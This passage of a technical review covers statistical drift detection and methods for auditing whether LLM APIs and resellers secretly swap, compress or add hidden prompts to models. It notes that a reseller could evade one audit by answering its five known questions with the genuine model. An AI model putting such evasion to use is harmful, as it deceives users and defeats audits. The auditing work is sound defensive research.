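*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* compared free monitoring libraries on aerial photographs. The shift lowered a classifier's accuracy from 98% on its own collection of photographs to 84% on another. Two libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, tested windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the KS test that adds up squared gaps, had a high detection rate even with 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance needed larger windows.

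The detection rates for these window tests are hard to interpret because the main text reports no false alarm rates. Trendyol's KS tests also detected every drift. A third library, PyTorch-OOD, scored images one at a time and separated the two collections poorly, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77.

A small simulation shows that MMD with default settings can fail on tabular data. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew daily batches from US census records with 14 features and gradually raised everyone's age by up to 20 years. KS tests caught the largest shifts on up to 90% of days, while MMD with a default Gaussian kernel caught almost none. This is probably because the data include a survey weight that runs into the hundreds of thousands, and the listed preparation steps don't include rescaling. Without rescaling, a 20-year change in age would add almost nothing to the distance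 between two records.

The Population Stability Index, with a common cut-off of 0.2, instead raised too many false alarms on small batches. With no drift, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 people, on 12 days with batches of 150 and on fewer than two with batches of 200. For the other tests, Singh's tables show identical counts with and without a Bonferroni correction, although Singh writes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms. The software had probably already applied a correction to the "uncorrected" results, because 14 uncorrected KS tests would raise a false alarm on about half of all days if the features were independent, and Singh's version did so on about one day in 100.

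### Has the model behind an interface changed?

Many companies use a language model through an API, which takes a prompt and returns a reply. The provider can compress the model to save money, add hidden instructions or substitute a cheaper model, and users may never find out. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat detecting such changes as a two-sample problem. They compare replies from a trusted copy of the model (the reference sample) with the API's replies to the same prompts (the deployment sample).

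Their test is MMD with a simple kernel for text. For prompts x and x′ with replies y and y′,

k = 1 if x = x′ and 0 otherwise, multiplied by the number of positions i at which yᵢ = y′ᵢ.

Each position holds a token (a word or part of one), so "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" score 2 if they answer the same prompt. This kernel is not characteristic, because it compares the tokens at each position separately. If one model answers "red car" or "blue van" equally often and another answers "red van" or "blue car" equally often, the MMD is zero. A kernel that counts only identical replies would detect this difference, but long replies are almost never identical, so it has little power in small samples.

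Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages. With an average of ten replies per prompt, median power at level 0.05 was 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. Power was much lower against the mildest compression, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32.

In summer 2024, "Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so a trusted copy was available for comparison. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Eleven of the 31 failed, including every one from Perplexity, and each audit cost less than $1. One Perplexity endpoint's replies differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo,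 a different company's model. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that co-author Percy Liang co-founded that company.

A model can fail a two-sample test without giving worse answers. On a coding benchmark, differences in maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between versions.

To check whether the model behind an API has changed, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and record the probabilities the model gives to the most likely first tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because of other traffic on the server, so a permutation test compares their averages. On 290 slightly altered models, the test distinguished changed from unchanged models with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for Model Equality Testing. Hourly checks for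 a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to LLM APIs, return these probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. They counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations, but this rule has no proven false alarm rate. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

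Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5. They found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers. They checked the identity of 24 endpoints with a classifier that recognises models by their replies, and 11 failed. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the three resellers tested.

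Providers often place hidden background instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. In *AgentProv* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues added system prompts to five models without changing their weights, then ran Model Equality Testing and a rank test described in *DiFR* (2025). The rank test scores replies by the probability a local copy of the model assigns to their tokens, then ranks the API's reply among about 100 local ones. If the models match, every rank is equally likely.

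Wang and colleagues proposed a third test. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and applies MMD to the model's choices. The table shows how many of the five unchanged models each test rejected.

| Added system prompt | Model Equality Testing | Rank test | Tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
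| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The tool-choice test still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. It rejected two of nine live endpoints, while Model Equality Testing rejected eight, but nobody outside the providers knows what those endpoints were running.

Wang and colleagues count the rejections in the table as false alarms. That is right for a user checking whether the provider swapped the model. But for a user checking whether an application will behave as before, a system prompt that changes the replies is a real shift, and a test should detect it.

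When asked to pick at random from a list of, for example, numbers or colours, a language model tends to favour certain options, and the favourites differ between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five such questions 50 times each and run a chi-squared test on each question. They combine the p-values by averaging tan(π(0.5 − p)), which lets one very small p-value dominate. For example, if one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005.

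One two-sample test was tried on 16 recent models, with each substituted for every other. For the four models examined most closely, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. But it is very sensitive to settings. Moderate changes, such as an instruction to reply in a particular data format, made it reject an unchanged DeepSeek model at least 99% of the time.

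A dishonest reseller might send only some requests to a cheaper model. Miao and colleagues estimate that share by maximum likelihood, much like estimating new label frequencies under label shift. In simulations where half the requests went to the cheaper model, the estimate was typically off by six percentage points with 50 replies per question and three points with 200. A reseller that recognises the test's five questions could evade detection by answering them with the genuine model.

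### Running a monitor from day to day

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* compared new batches with either a fixed set of older data or a moving reference, made up of the data just before each batch. A moving reference suits sudden changes but can miss slow ones. If the share of portable X-rays rises by one percentage point a week, comparing each week with the previous one shows a difference of only one point, while a fixed reference shows 26 points after half a year. The fixed reference seems the better default for a model that stays the same, since the team checked the model on those data. After a planned change, such as a new scanner, the team should recheck the model and then choose a new reference. In either design, a random sample is safer than the first rows of a table.

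The planning simulations described earlier are a better guide to batch size than a library's default. A team that uses a fixed cut-off has to reset it whenever the batch size changes.

An alarm is hard to investigate if nobody kept the inputs. Where privacy rules allow, a team should store the tested samples, the versions of the model and the representation, the sampling rule, and the method for setting the threshold. It should also check that the columns it monitors contain information. In Trendyol's table, 148 of 158 numeric columns, including the counts of users and shopping carts, were zero in every row, so a monitor on those columns would have detected no shift.

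For a language-model service, the log should include the prompts, settings, dates and full replies. The token count is also useful, because if the provider reports more tokens than the user sent, even after allowing for standard formatting, it has probably added hidden text. In a scan of 75 endpoints, Wang and colleagues found that 44% departed from the model's official format.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using a cheap, frequent test to trigger a more thorough one. Someone still has to be responsible for acting on an alarm. In a hospital, that person should be able to look at the raw cases, have a few of them labeled, and change the threshold or withdraw the model. A customer of an API can't inspect the model and may get no answer from the provider, so the practical response is to rerun its own quality checks and switch providers if the model fails them.

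Zhang and colleagues want papers to disclose which endpoint produced their results and, where possible, to verify it. Dolin and colleagues say that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration emphasises statistically valid monitoring of how medical software performs in use, but that clinicians tend to check average performance by hand from time to time and may notice a decline only after it has harmed patients.

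Dolin and colleagues call for monitoring with explicit error rates, assumptions fixed in advance and reproducible results. Their plan is to test for shift and for lower performance, then look for the patient groups affected, so that the hospital can collect labels for those groups first and recalibrate the model. The shortage of labels remains an open problem. Hospitals could substitute an outcome that is known sooner, such as 30-day readmission in place of a 90-day outcome, but the link between the two can weaken over time. The proposal covers only predictive models, such as those that produce diagnoses or risk scores, and excludes language models.
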